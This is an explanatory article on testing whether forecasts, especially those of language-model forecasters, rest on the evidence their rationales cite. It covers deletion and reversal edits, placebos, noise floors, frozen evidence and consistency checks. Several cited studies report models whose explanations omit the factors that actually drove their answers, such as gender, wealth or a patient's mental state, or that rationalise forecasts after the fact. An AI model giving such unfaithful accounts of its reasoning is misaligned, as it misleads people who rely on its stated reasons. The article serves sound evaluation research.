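# Testing whether a forecast rests on the evidence it cites

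## What it means for a forecast to rest on its stated reasons

A probabilistic forecast is a stated probability that a described event will happen by a given date. Forecasters often attach a rationale, the written reasons for the number, and most rationales cite facts, such as a data release or a precedent. When the forecaster is a large language model, the rationale also includes the model's visible chain of thought, the working it writes out before its answer. Sometimes the cited facts did not lead the forecaster to the number, though readers tend to assume they did. Researchers have developed several ways to check. The most direct is to remove a cited fact, ask again, and see whether the number and the reasons change.

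Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.70 that the central bank will cut its main rate in June, citing a recent fall in inflation as the main reason. An experimenter deletes the fall in inflation from every document the forecaster receives, and the forecast drops to 0.55. If the experimenter instead changes the documents to show that inflation rose, the forecast drops to 0.35. Each of these deliberate changes is called a perturbation. The experimenter also makes a placebo edit, a change of similar size that should not matter to the question. Changing the name of the building where the bank's committee meets, for example, gives a forecast of 0.68. These numbers are invented, but experiments on real forecasters have the same structure.

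*Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied 55,463 forecasts with written rationales from a geopolitical tournament that the US intelligence research agency IARPA sponsored between 2011 and 2015. The median rationale was 35 words long. Nobody can fit everything that influenced a forecast into 35 words, so some gap between a forecaster's stated and actual reasons is normal. It matters how wide the gap is and whether it misleads.

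### Why readers rely on rationales

A reader can check a forecast about June by waiting. Once enough questions have resolved, the forecaster has a track record, and a good one is a reason to trust the next forecast whether or not its rationale makes sense. AI forecasters now do well by that standard. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* puts the best of them about level with people picked for their outstanding records. Wilson (2026) reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that, in a contest on the forecasting site Metaculus, ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily produce.

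Many of the questions people most want answered give no such feedback, so readers judge the forecasts by their reasons instead. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, point out that questions about threats to humanity's survival may take decades to resolve, too late to help anyone choose a policy, and that a bare figure such as 42% frustrates people. *The rationale shaped hole at the heart of forecasting*, a 2024 essay from the forecasting company FutureSearch, argues that forecasters' reasons and models are often worth more than their final numbers, especially on questions about advanced AI. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, accepts that AI equals or beats the best humans on ordinary questions but leaves open how far this carries over to less ordinary ones, such as what would follow if some other event happened first.

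Checking a forecast's stated reasons helps a reader judge the forecast only if those reasons helped produce it. If a forecast of 0.70 cites inflation figures but the 0.70 came from something else, a reader who confirms the figures learns nothing about the 0.70. The reader will also expect the forecast to drop when inflation changes direction, but it may stay the same.

### Persuasion without production

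Philosophers call the relation between a belief and the reason for which a person holds it the epistemic basing relation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* describes a much-disputed case from Keith Lehrer. Everyone believes that a lawyer's client committed eight murders. The lawyer, who is superstitious, consults the cards and becomes certain that the client is innocent of the eighth. He then goes back over the evidence and finds a complicated argument for the same conclusion, which he correctly sees is good. But the crimes are so horrible that he, like everyone else, badly wants to believe that the killer of all eight has been found, and only his faith in the cards, not the argument, could overcome that wish. Lehrer intuitively thought that the argument could still give the lawyer knowledge. Alvin Goldman, picturing a man whose belief is determined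 solely by the cards, thought it plainly could not.

Whoever is right about knowledge, the brief this lawyer would write is a persuasive rationale that did not produce the verdict, and no reader could tell this from the brief. Removing each support in turn would reveal it, because he would keep his belief if the argument were discredited but give it up if the cards were. Bondy (2017), in *Epistemic basing relation*, describes a dispositional account that uses this test as the definition. Roughly, a belief rests on a reason if the person is disposed to revise it or give it up on losing the reason. Bondy separately lists an account based on what people would say in defence of their beliefs. A written rationale is such a defence, whereas an experimenter who deletes a fact is testing the disposition. Not every philosopher would accept deletion as the criterion, though. On Marshall Swain's counterfactual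 theory, the argument does count among the lawyer's reasons, because it would have sustained his belief had the cards been absent, even though deleting the argument alone changes nothing.

*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) examined language models forecasting events whose outcomes they might already know from training, under instructions to forecast as though they did not. The models with the most training in extended reasoning wrote the cleanest chains of thought, but their forecasts differed most from those made in real ignorance. The paper takes this to suggest that such training teaches models to rationalise predictions. It also explains that forecasting is hard to check because, while a reader can look for logical errors in mathematics, there is no single correct line of reasoning to a probability of 0.70.

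*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which Eternis-Forecaster 32B, a forecasting model, had to answer at once, with an empty chain of thought. On 67% of test questions it gave the answer that it most often gave after reasoning in full. Its stated confidence hardly differed, and full reasoning added only 1.9 percentage points of accuracy. So the forecast was mostly in place before the rationale began, which fits poorly with the natural picture of a forecaster working from the facts to the number through the written steps. The rationale could still be correct, because the model had already read the news articles in its prompt, and an explanation written after the forecast is formed can still accurately identify which article mattered.

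### Accuracy, plausibility, faithfulness and consistency

Accuracy is how close forecasts come to what happens. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If the bank cuts in June, the forecast of 0.70 scores (0.70 − 1)² = 0.09. If it does not, the forecast scores (0.70 − 0)² = 0.49. Scores are averaged over many questions, and lower is better. A person who always answers 0.5 gets 0.25. *The rationale shaped hole at the heart of forecasting* gives Metaculus's average as 0.11 overall and 0.182 on questions about AI. The formula does not include the rationale, so a forecaster can be right for the wrong reasons, as Karger and colleagues warn, and score just as well.

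Plausibility is how convincing a rationale is to a reader. "Inflation has fallen, so the bank has room to cut" would convince most people, even if the forecast it accompanied had been chosen at random. In the tournament data, Karvetski and colleagues found that other forecasters' ratings of a rationale's usefulness correlated at 0.62 with the square root of its word count and at only 0.07 with the accuracy of the forecast. In a second dataset, ratings of helpfulness correlated somewhat more strongly with accuracy, at 0.19.

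People also follow explanations when they should not. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, gave 320 people AI predictions about strangers' incomes or students' grades, some with a written explanation. The explanations made people go along with the AI more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong, and did not meaningfully improve accuracy. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), model-written arguments for or against an answer to a commonsense question changed how plausible people found the answer. Neither experiment used forecasts of world events, but if arguments can sway people on commonsense questions, there is little reason to expect people to resist them on forecasts of interest rates.

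Faithfulness is the degree to which a rationale reports what produced the forecast. Suppose the 0.70 came almost entirely from a news item about bond prices, but the rationale mentions only inflation. The rationale is unfaithful even if every sentence in it is true. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that it is dangerous to confuse faithfulness with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes the accompanying explanation. If that explanation is convincing but unfaithful, it may be the worst case. They also argue that human ratings of explanations cannot measure faithfulness, because a person who already understood how the model decided would not need the explanation. They recommend treating faithfulness as a matter of degree,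 since any short account of a large computation leaves something out. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, add that current training pushes language models towards plausibility, because they learn from a vast range of human writing and then from human feedback, and neither provides a check on whether an explanation is true of the model.

Consistency concerns only the numbers. Forecasts on logically linked questions should obey the rules of probability. A forecaster who gives 0.70 to a cut in June and 0.60 to a cut in June or July has made a mistake, because a June cut would make both events happen. But consistent numbers need not come from the stated reasons, since the lawyer's cards might also produce them.

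Someone reading a long-range forecast needs its stated reasons to be faithful as well as helpful, because part of the point of reading them is to learn which news should change the number. Some people doubt that faithfulness deserves so much attention. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) favours a demanding standard but sets out the pragmatic view that a rationale counts as an explanation if it helps the user understand or contest a decision. It also notes that people's reports about themselves are selective too, and sometimes made up afterwards. Both points are fair, but a rationale can be helpful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words in its input when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would do better with the highlights than without them, but the highlights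 would describe nothing about how the system works.

### How much the inflation figure counts for

Deleting the fall in inflation took the forecast from 0.70 to 0.55. To see how much weight the forecaster gave the fact, it helps to convert each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p). The forecast of 0.70 is odds of 0.70/0.30 = 2.33, and 0.55 is odds of 1.22. By Bayes' rule,

odds with the evidence = odds without it × likelihood ratio.

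The likelihood ratio is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if the event will happen than if it will not. Here it is 2.33/1.22, or about 1.9, so the forecaster behaves as though a fall in inflation were 1.9 times as probable when a cut is coming as when it is not. This ratio compares the odds given with the fact to the odds given without it. When the fact is reversed instead of omitted, the forecast is 0.35, or odds of 0.54, and the ratio rises to 2.33/0.54, or about 4.3.

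If inflation can only fall or rise, the three forecasts together imply that a forecaster with no inflation news thinks a fall is 57% likely, because 0.57 × 0.70 + 0.43 × 0.35 = 0.55. Inflation would then fall in 73% of the cases that end in a cut and 38% of the cases that do not, and the ratio of 73 to 38 is again 1.9. This assumes that the forecaster infers nothing from the missing inflation figure. A forecaster who finds it odd that the documents never mention inflation may treat the omission as evidence, and the 1.9 would then combine the effect of the inflation news with the effect of its omission.

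The log-odds of a forecast is the natural logarithm of its odds, and the effects of independent pieces of evidence add up on this scale. The forecast of 0.70 has log-odds of 0.85 and the forecast of 0.55 has log-odds of 0.20, so the inflation figure contributes 0.65. The placebo edit moved the log-odds by 0.09. Researchers have a practical reason to prefer log-odds, because the same evidence moves a confident forecast by fewer percentage points. Removing a fact that contributes 0.65 lowers a forecast of 0.70 by fifteen percentage points but lowers a forecast of 0.95 by only four. An experimenter who measures the change in percentage points may therefore wrongly conclude that confident forecasters ignore their evidence.

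### What a test can measure

After an edit, the experimenter can examine both the new probability and the new rationale. Sarfati and colleagues start from the principle that a faithful chain of thought should change when the evidence behind the forecast changes. They measured the shift in the stated probability and, separately, how far the text of the reasoning changed beyond its ordinary variation. Ordinary variation must be accounted for because a model that answers the same prompt twice rarely gives the same words and often gives a different number. The usual size of that difference is the noise floor, and a shift of 0.02 after a placebo edit may be nothing more. Each of the two measurements can show a change or no change, so there are four possible results.

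| Forecast | Rationale | Example | First reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves | Changes | Without the inflation figure the forecast is 0.55, and the forecaster now calls the case for a cut weak | The fact mattered and the rationale shows it |
| Moves | Does not change | Without a news item on bond prices the forecast is 0.55, and the rationale discusses only inflation, as before | Unreported influence |
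| Does not move | Changes | The inflation argument disappears, poor retail sales take its place, and the forecast is still 0.70 | The cited fact was decoration |
| Does not move | Does not change | After the placebo edit the forecast is 0.68, with the same argument | The edited detail played no part |

The first interpretation of a deletion test can be wrong. A forecast may stay at 0.70 after a document is deleted because another document makes the same point. If a forecaster still cites a fall in inflation that is no longer in the documents, the likely explanation is memory or a careless edit. When experimenters insert an article instead, they check whether the rationale mentions it. Sarfati and colleagues sorted their cases of planted false news this way.

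Researchers disagree about which kind of test to trust. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so every measure of faithfulness is a proxy with its own assumptions, and conclusions vary across tasks and models. Some researchers edit the evidence, reasoning that a forecast does not rest on a reason that makes no difference to it. Others leave the documents unchanged and ask the forecaster related questions. If falling inflation is why the forecaster expects a cut, the conditional forecast F(cut | inflation rises), the probability of a cut if inflation rises, should be well below 0.70 and consistent with the forecaster's other answers.

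Another proposal is that a rationale is a good account of the forecaster if reading it helps someone predict what the forecaster will answer. Jacovi and Goldberg trace a version of this to Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim, who suggested asking people to simulate a model's decision from its input and explanation. Those who trust neither the text nor the reader train probes, small classifiers that read information from a model's internal activations, and check whether the readings shift when the evidence changes but the written reasoning does not.

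## The case for editing the evidence

If a fact helped to produce a forecast, changing the fact should change the forecast. The best argument for testing forecasters this way is that nothing they write can establish whether they relied on the evidence they cite. Lehrer's superstitious lawyer, for example, relies on tarot cards, but a brief he wrote could not reveal this.

*FaithLM*, by Chuang, Wang and colleagues, defines an explanation as faithful if contradicting its content shifts the prediction. Sarfati and colleagues measure several responses to the same altered prompt, a practice they took from a framework in *Faithfulness metrics don't measure faithfulness* (2026), by Yoav Gur-Arieh, Ana Marasović and Mor Geva.

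Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, give an example of what a reader can miss by only reading a model's explanations. They asked GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, 100 times whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified to be a nurse. It chose the woman 74% of the time, and its explanations cited skills, traits and age, but never gender. They then swapped the genders and changed nothing else, and the model chose the older candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time. One of the new explanations credited her with more life and work experience. Each explanation is reasonable by itself, so a reader who saw only one version of the question would have had no reason to suspect that gender affected the answer.

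This method is better suited to language models than to people. A person who has read that inflation fell cannot forget it on demand, so an experimenter usually has to give the original and edited evidence to different people. A model with no stored memory starts each run afresh, so the experimenter can test it on both versions as many times as the budget allows. The method also requires only inputs and outputs, so outsiders can use it even though they cannot inspect the internals of most leading models.

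### A test from start to finish

For the 0.70 forecast of a rate cut in June, the experimenter fixes the set of documents and asks the forecaster for a probability, a rationale and a list of the documents it relied on. The experimenter then lists the facts cited in the response, along with some facts that the documents contain but the rationale leaves out. Editing the cited facts can show that a stated reason did not affect the forecast, but the experimenter must also edit uncited facts to find an influence the forecaster did not report.

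Suppose an edit makes inflation rise instead of fall. The original figure probably appears in several places. One article reports it, another quotes the bank's governor as pleased with it, and a third uses it to explain a rally in bond prices. If the edit changes only the first article, the documents contradict each other, and a lower forecast may reflect that contradiction more than the rise in inflation.

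The bond rally is harder to deal with than the quotation. If inflation had risen, bond prices would probably have fallen, so a rally looks odd beside the edited inflation figure. But reversing the rally too changes two pieces of evidence at once. The experimenter can legitimately keep the rally and give it another explanation, to measure the effect of the inflation figure alone, or reverse it, to measure the combined effect of inflation and its consequences. The experimenter should decide which to measure before seeing any results.

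Most experimenters now have a language model write the edits, and its output can follow the required format but make no sense. *Counterfactual Self-Evolving Agents for Evidence-Grounded Reasoning* (2026) describes a system that proposed a glucose value of 150 and a heart rate of 80 for a patient. The template added these numbers to the patient's existing values, raising glucose from 111 to 261 mg/dL and heart rate from 69 to 149 beats a minute. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) applied Matton and colleagues' editing method to records of breast cancer patients and got medically inconsistent cases. It is therefore worth asking someone who does not know what was edited to read the finished documents and mark anything that looks out of place.

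The experimenter then gives the forecaster the original and edited prompts in separate runs. A model that sees both versions in one conversation can change its forecast just because the comparison suggests that a change is expected. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, used separate calls to collect the probabilities before and after new information. Jhang also warns about forecasts that start at an extreme. If a model already gives 100%, strengthening the evidence cannot raise the probability, so the experimenter cannot tell whether the new information had any influence.

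Each prompt needs many runs. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) used ten runs of the original prompt and ten of each version with a segment missing. It kept only prompts on which the model gave the same answer in at least 70% of the original runs, to avoid mistaking instability for an effect of the missing segment. But this filter discards prompts with less consistent answers, which may be the ones where a single fact matters most.

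### What each kind of edit tests

Removing a fact tests whether the forecast depended on it, given everything else in the documents. Sarfati and colleagues took 354 questions and dropped one news article at a time from the prompt of Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a smaller relative of the 32B model. Dropping an article removes every fact in it, so a shift in the forecast shows that the article mattered, but not which of its facts did. Their questions were also open-ended, such as which court would hold a rapper's first hearing, and the probability was the model's confidence in whatever answer it gave. If the model switched from one court to another but gave both a probability of 0.6, its forecast would appear unchanged. Asking for the probability of one fixed event avoids this problem.

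Reversing a fact tests whether the forecast depends on the fact's content. Deleting the fall in inflation leaves the forecaster with less information, so the drop from 0.70 to 0.55 might reflect general caution. Reversing it to a rise leaves the amount of information about the same. A forecaster that uses the figure properly should give a lower probability after the reversal than after the deletion, as the invented forecaster does at 0.35. If it had given 0.55 both times, it would have been treating a rise in inflation the same as a missing figure.

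Removing a detail and swapping it can reveal different influences on the same answer. Matton and colleagues used a question about a rich man and a low-income man helping with a library bake sale, in which the low-income man asks for help with measurements. The question asks which man is generally incompetent. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet nearly always answered that nobody could tell. When the experimenters removed the references to wealth, both GPT models often chose the man asking for help, so the mention of wealth was part of the reason they had not chosen him before, probably because of safety training. When the experimenters instead swapped the men's wealth, so that the rich man was the one asking for help, both GPT models became more likely to choose the man asking for help. For GPT-3.5 the probability more than doubled. The GPT models' explanations for their original answers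 cited the question's ambiguity and did not mention wealth.

Graded strengthening tests whether the size of a fact matters. An experimenter might write versions in which inflation falls by 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 percentage points and check that the probability of a cut rises in that order. A forecaster that responds to the word "fell" and ignores the figure will give much the same answer each time. Jhang pairs a strengthening statement with a weakening one. If the original forecast is P, the strengthened one A and the weakened one B, the average movement in the expected direction is

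½[(A − P) + (P − B)] = ½(A − B).

P cancels, so noise in the original forecast does no harm.

A model can respond strongly to one quantity in a text and barely at all to another. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, in scenarios where they could inspect safety evidence or skip it. Raising the severity of the possible harm made the models switch from skipping the evidence to inspecting it in 79–100% of selected cases, depending on the model. Changing the stated probability of harm had far less effect. An experimenter who changed only the severity would have concluded that the models were very attentive to risk.

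Inserting a new fact into the evidence tests whether a forecaster would use it. This cannot show that the original forecast rested on its stated reasons, because the new fact was not among them. It does show how easily the forecaster can be misled and whether it reports the influence. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026) inserted fabricated news articles and, for comparison, genuine articles in the same position. The fabricated article changed the decision in 64% of tests on stocks and 52% on market questions, and the genuine article in 22% and 17%. Genuine articles therefore changed the decision about a third as often, and without that comparison an experimenter would have attributed the whole effect to the fabrication.

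### How many runs a test needs

Suppose that single forecasts on the same prompt scatter around their average with a standard deviation σ of 0.10. If the experimenter averages n runs of the original and n runs of the edited prompt, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

SE = σ√(2/n).

With three runs per prompt, the standard error is 0.10 × √(2/3), or about 0.08. If the scatter is roughly normal, an edit with no effect will seem to move the forecast by more than 0.05 slightly over half the time. Reducing the standard error to 0.02 takes n = 2σ²/SE² = 0.02/0.0004 = 50 runs per prompt. An edit with no effect then crosses the 0.05 threshold about once in 80 tries.

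Sarfati and colleagues averaged three runs per prompt and counted forecast shifts above 0.05 as high-impact. Of 1,303 article removals, 460 (35%) met that threshold. A standard deviation of 0.10 between runs would produce more crossings than that from noise alone, so their model must have been steadier. But a standard deviation of about 0.066 would produce 35% even if no article mattered. They reran the original prompts through the same pipeline to exclude run-to-run variation, but three runs on each side are too few to exclude it for any single article. False crossings are a particular problem here because there is no reason for the written reasoning to change when a shift is only noise, which makes the shift look exactly like unreported influence.

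All the removals for one question also share the same original runs. If those three runs happen to come out high, every article on that question will seem to have raised the forecast. Running the original more often than the edited versions reduces this problem, and it takes little extra computation because every comparison uses the same original runs.

Averaging the signed shifts over many questions also helps, because random shifts up and down cancel. Averaging absolute shifts does not remove this noise. With a standard error of 0.08, edits that have no effect still produce an average absolute shift of about 0.065. A study that reports only absolute shifts therefore needs to subtract the shift that reruns or placebo edits produce.

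An experimenter testing a single forecast cannot pool results across questions, so each prompt has to be run many times. Testing eight facts, with an edit and a placebo for each, takes 17 prompts including the original, and running each prompt 50 times produces 850 forecasts. That is practical for a language model with a fixed set of documents, but not for one that searches the web at length on every run.

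### Why reruns are not a sufficient control

Rerunning an unchanged prompt measures the noise floor but not how a model reacts to a change of wording, and every edit to a fact also changes the wording. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time. When they only paraphrased a sentence, the model changed its answer 14.1% of the time, so the first figure is little evidence of sensitivity to gender.

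They also revisited a study of medical triage with two Llama models from Meta, making four kinds of edit to patients' descriptions. Of 24 combinations of edit, task and model, 14 produced effects larger than the variation between reruns. For 12 of those 14, the effect was no longer distinguishable when compared with that of paraphrasing. Researchers who control only for reruns in a forecasting experiment could make the same mistake and attribute to the inflation figure an effect that any rewriting of the article would have had.

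The placebo has to change about as much text as the edit it is compared with. On one triage question, paraphrasing 5% of the text altered 6% of the answers, and paraphrasing 60% altered 14%. Changing the name of the building where the bank's committee meets is therefore a poor placebo for an edit that runs through three articles. A better one would rewrite about as many words in the same articles on a subject with no bearing on interest rates, such as the building's refurbishment.

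Yang and colleagues checked whether so strict a control would hide real effects by swapping the patient's gender and asking the models whether the patient was male. The answers flipped 87% of the time for the smaller Llama and 96% for the larger. Their method also detected a subtler effect in Qwen models from Alibaba, which read biographies and chose between "professor" and "nurse". Making the subject female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, although the final answer hardly ever changed. The inflation figure in the bank example contributes 0.65, so the method can detect effects of about that size, at least when there are enough cases and the experimenter records probabilities as well as answers.

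Yang and colleagues concede that a paraphrase can slightly alter the meaning. This makes the placebo too hard to beat, so a fact that fails to beat it may still have had some influence. Newer models are also sensitive to how evidence is presented. In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, reframing the same background evidence as a newly discovered report flipped 48–80% of 25 selected cases per model, even though it added nothing about how likely or severe the harm was. Those cases were chosen because they were borderline, but a forecast near 0.5 may be just as easy to change.

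### Comparing what matters with what gets mentioned

A single edit shows whether one fact mattered. To judge whole explanations, Matton and colleagues measured the influence of every element in a question and compared it with how often the explanations mention that element. They call these elements concepts. In a forecast, the concepts would be facts such as the inflation figure.

An auxiliary model, GPT-4o, lists the concepts in the question, finds plausible alternative values for each, and rewrites the question with one concept changed or missing. The model under test answers every version 50 times. The causal effect of a concept is the distance between the answers to the edited question and the answers to the original, averaged over the edits to that concept. Their measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for a yes-or-no event with probability p before the edit and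 q after it is

D = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

D is zero if the edit changes nothing and grows as the probabilities move further apart. For the invented forecasts, D is 0.05 for deleting the fall in inflation, 0.26 for reversing it and 0.001 for the placebo. D is never negative, so a forecaster that raised its forecast on bad news would still get credit for a large effect. A forecasting test therefore has to check the direction separately.

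Matton and colleagues then use the auxiliary model to find the share of explanations, for both the original and the edited questions, that imply the concept influenced the answer. This share is the concept's mention rate. The faithfulness score for a question is the correlation between effect and mention rate across all its concepts. It is close to 1 when explanations mention influential concepts often and the others seldom, and negative when they tend to do the reverse. Because a question may have too few concepts for a reliable correlation, the researchers fit a statistical model to all the questions together, assuming that the correlation is similar from one question to the next. They pool the estimates of the effects in a separate model, assuming that concepts of the same kind, such as clinical tests, have effects of similar size.

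They tried the method on 30 questions designed to elicit social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams.

| Model | Social bias questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The ranges are 90% credible intervals, and they overlap so much that the oldest model's apparent win means little. All three models date from mid-2024 or earlier, and their scores are no guide to current models. The individual cases are more useful because they show what kind of fault the method can find. One medical question concerned the long-term treatment of a 19-year-old woman with signs of anorexia who had collapsed at cheerleading practice. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect of any concept on Claude's answer, at 0.32, but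 Claude's explanations never mentioned it. They nearly always mentioned her vital signs and her refusal of further treatment, which had effects of 0.10 or less, so they would have led a doctor to check the wrong things.

Matton and colleagues acknowledge that the method can fail when concepts are correlated, as inflation and bond prices are. Mayne and colleagues add that changing one concept at a time misses interactions, such as when falling inflation might matter to a forecaster only if unemployment is rising. An experimenter can change facts in pairs, but eight facts make 28 pairs. Mayne and colleagues prefer to use real records that differ in at most two features, which guarantees that every case is plausible. This works for heart patients because there are many of them. There is no large set of central bank meetings that differ only in the inflation figure, so for most forecasts someone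 will have to write the alternative.

### Why the evidence must be frozen

Many forecasting systems search the web for their own documents, which can undermine a test that edits the evidence. If the experimenter deletes an inflation report and the system searches again, it may find another one. It may also find newer articles unrelated to the edit, and these will change the forecast.

Tao, Li and Fan (2026), in *FORECASTGYM*, solve this by recording the evidence in advance. Starting in September 2026, they took 150 open questions from the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi, and every two days stored what four commercial search services returned for each. Once the outcomes were known, they replayed the stored results offline to language models that their developers had released before the questions opened. They write the forecast at time t as

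pₜ = f(q, Eₜ, Mₜ₋₁),

where q is the question, Eₜ the evidence from one search service, Mₜ₋₁ the notes and earlier forecast that the system carries forward, and f the model. Each experiment changes one of these components and holds the others fixed. The forecaster returns a probability, a short rationale and the identifying numbers of the items it relied on, so anyone who wants to edit the cited facts has a list to start from. Tao and colleagues compared models, search services and kinds of memory and did not alter individual facts, but their frozen record is what such a test requires.

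Evidence should be recorded before the event, because a search made afterwards can reveal the outcome even with a filter that admits only pages from before the forecast date. Tao and colleagues tested such filters on 60 settled questions. The filtered results nearly stated the outcome for 92% of the questions with the search service Exa, 60% with Tavily and 43% with Serper. Only 37% of the documents in their main collection carried a date, and a preview of a match can keep its early date after the publisher has rewritten it to include the score. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash achieved a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.080 on Exa's filtered results, against 0.224 on evidence recorded live. Editing such documents would test very little. If an experimenter removed the fall in inflation, the forecast would stay the same because another page reports that the bank cut its rate, and the experimenter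 would conclude that the inflation figure was irrelevant.

Even when the documents are frozen, a fact deleted from them can remain in the forecaster's notes. One recorded question was whether Norges Bank, Norway's central bank, would raise its rate in September. All four models kept notes that stressed softer inflation, and their forecasts drifted down while the market's rose. The bank raised its rate. Testing whether softer inflation was holding those forecasts down would have required deleting it from the notes as well as from the news.

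## The case for checking agreement across linked questions

Checking whether forecasts on linked questions agree can reveal an error before the outcome is known. If a forecaster gives 0.70 to a rate cut in June and 0.60 to a cut in June or July, at least one of these numbers is wrong, because the second event includes the first. The check doesn't require anyone to read or believe either rationale. It also avoids the work of editing the evidence, which requires an experimenter to write documents that still make sense, find a fair placebo and decide how far the forecast ought to move.

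Checking whether linked forecasts agree matters most on long-range questions, because we can already see whether a forecast about 2036 contradicts another forecast. The standard is also hard to dispute. People can reasonably disagree about how much a fall in inflation should change a forecast, but not about whether a rate cut in June counts as a rate cut in June or July.

### Errors a beginner can see

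In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) studied how to find mistakes in a system that is better at its task than the people examining it. One system they tested was Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays so far above human level that no human can reliably judge its assessment of a position. But when a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or reflecting the board does not change who is winning. Fluri and colleagues found positions where doing so changed Leela's estimate of a player's winning chances by as much as 69%. Large discrepancies were rare, but even a beginner can see that each one proves the program's estimate was wrong for at least one of the two boards.

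Forecasting presents the same difficulty for a different reason, because the right answer exists but nobody knows it yet. Fluri and colleagues put four kinds of linked question to GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, OpenAI's leading models at the time. They asked for the probability of an event and of its opposite, which must sum to 1. They asked the same question in several wordings. They asked about quantities that can change in only one direction, such as how many people will have climbed Mount Everest by 2025, 2028, 2032, 2036 and 2040. Finally, they asked for the probabilities of two events, A and B, and of each given the other. By Bayes' rule, these forecasts, written F, must satisfy F(A|B) × F(B) = F(B|A) × F(A).

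The researchers scored each violation from 0 to 1 and called it strong if it exceeded 0.2. GPT-4 had strong violations on 10.9% of the opposites, 12.5% of the rewordings, 16.0% of the one-directional quantities and 58.8% of the Bayes' rule questions. GPT-3.5-turbo did worse on all four, with 52.6% on the opposites. The Bayes' rule figure is not comparable with the others because the researchers took the square root of the discrepancy for that check alone. Any discrepancy above 0.04 therefore counted as strong, whereas the probabilities for a pair of opposites had to add up to less than 0.8 or more than 1.2.

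Fluri and colleagues repeated the rewording experiment with four identical copies of each question to estimate how many of the contradictions came from random sampling. Random variation accounted for less than 20% of the strong violations.

Fluri and colleagues also tried to remove the contradictions by instruction. When they told GPT-4 to write out the opposite question first and answer both together, its strong violations on opposites fell from 10.9% to 2.9%. However, its strong violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3% on rewordings and from 58.8% to 68.6% on Bayes' rule. They treat this as only slight evidence, but it suggests that a forecaster can learn to pass one check without forming a more coherent view of the world. They also warn that a model that passes every check may still have faults the checks missed.

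### How to build a check

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a general method in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. Each check specifies how forecasts must relate when their questions are related in a particular way. For example, if one question is the opposite of another, their forecasts must sum to 1. The rule has to hold however events turn out, so a forecaster who knew the future would pass.

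The table lists their ten checks. The last column shows passing answers from a forecaster who has not yet seen the inflation figure. P is a rate cut in June, Q is a fall in inflation, S is a cut in June or July, and R is a further cut in September.

| Check | What the forecasts must satisfy | Answers that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | F(P) + F(not P) = 1 | 0.55 + 0.45 = 1 |
| Paraphrase | F(P) = F(P in other words) | 0.55 = 0.55 |
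| Consequence | F(P) ≤ F(S), because P implies S | 0.55 ≤ 0.65 |
| AndOr | F(P) + F(Q) = F(P or Q) + F(P and Q) | 0.55 + 0.57 = 0.72 + 0.40 |
| And | F(P and Q) is at least F(P) + F(Q) − 1 (and 0), and at most the smaller of F(P) and F(Q) | 0.12 ≤ 0.40 ≤ 0.55 |
| Or | F(P or Q) is at least the larger of F(P) and F(Q), and at most their sum (and 1) | 0.57 ≤ 0.72 ≤ 1 |
| But | F(P or Q) = F(P) + F(Q but not P) | 0.72 = 0.55 + 0.17 |
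| Cond | F(P) × F(Q given P) = F(P and Q) | 0.55 × 0.73 = 0.40 |
| CondCond | F(P) × F(Q given P) × F(R given P and Q) = F(P, Q and R) | 0.55 × 0.73 × 0.50 = 0.20 |
| ExpEvidence | F(P) = F(P given Q) × F(Q) + F(P given not Q) × (1 − F(Q)) | 0.55 = 0.70 × 0.57 + 0.35 × 0.43 |

Writing thousands of linked questions by hand would be slow, so Paleka and colleagues automated it. They started with 1,242 resolved questions, of which 242 came from Metaculus and the prediction market Manifold and 1,000 were written by a language model from news articles. They also generated 900 questions that resolve by 2028 and built 3,000 more checks from them. Nobody can yet score forecasts on these later questions for accuracy.

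GPT-4o then combined these base questions into sets. Questions paired at random make strange combinations, such as SpaceX's value given a rise in Sri Lanka's rice production, and the strangeness alone might distort a forecaster's answer. The researchers therefore had a model score 2,000 possible combinations for relevance and kept the 200 highest-scoring ones for each check.

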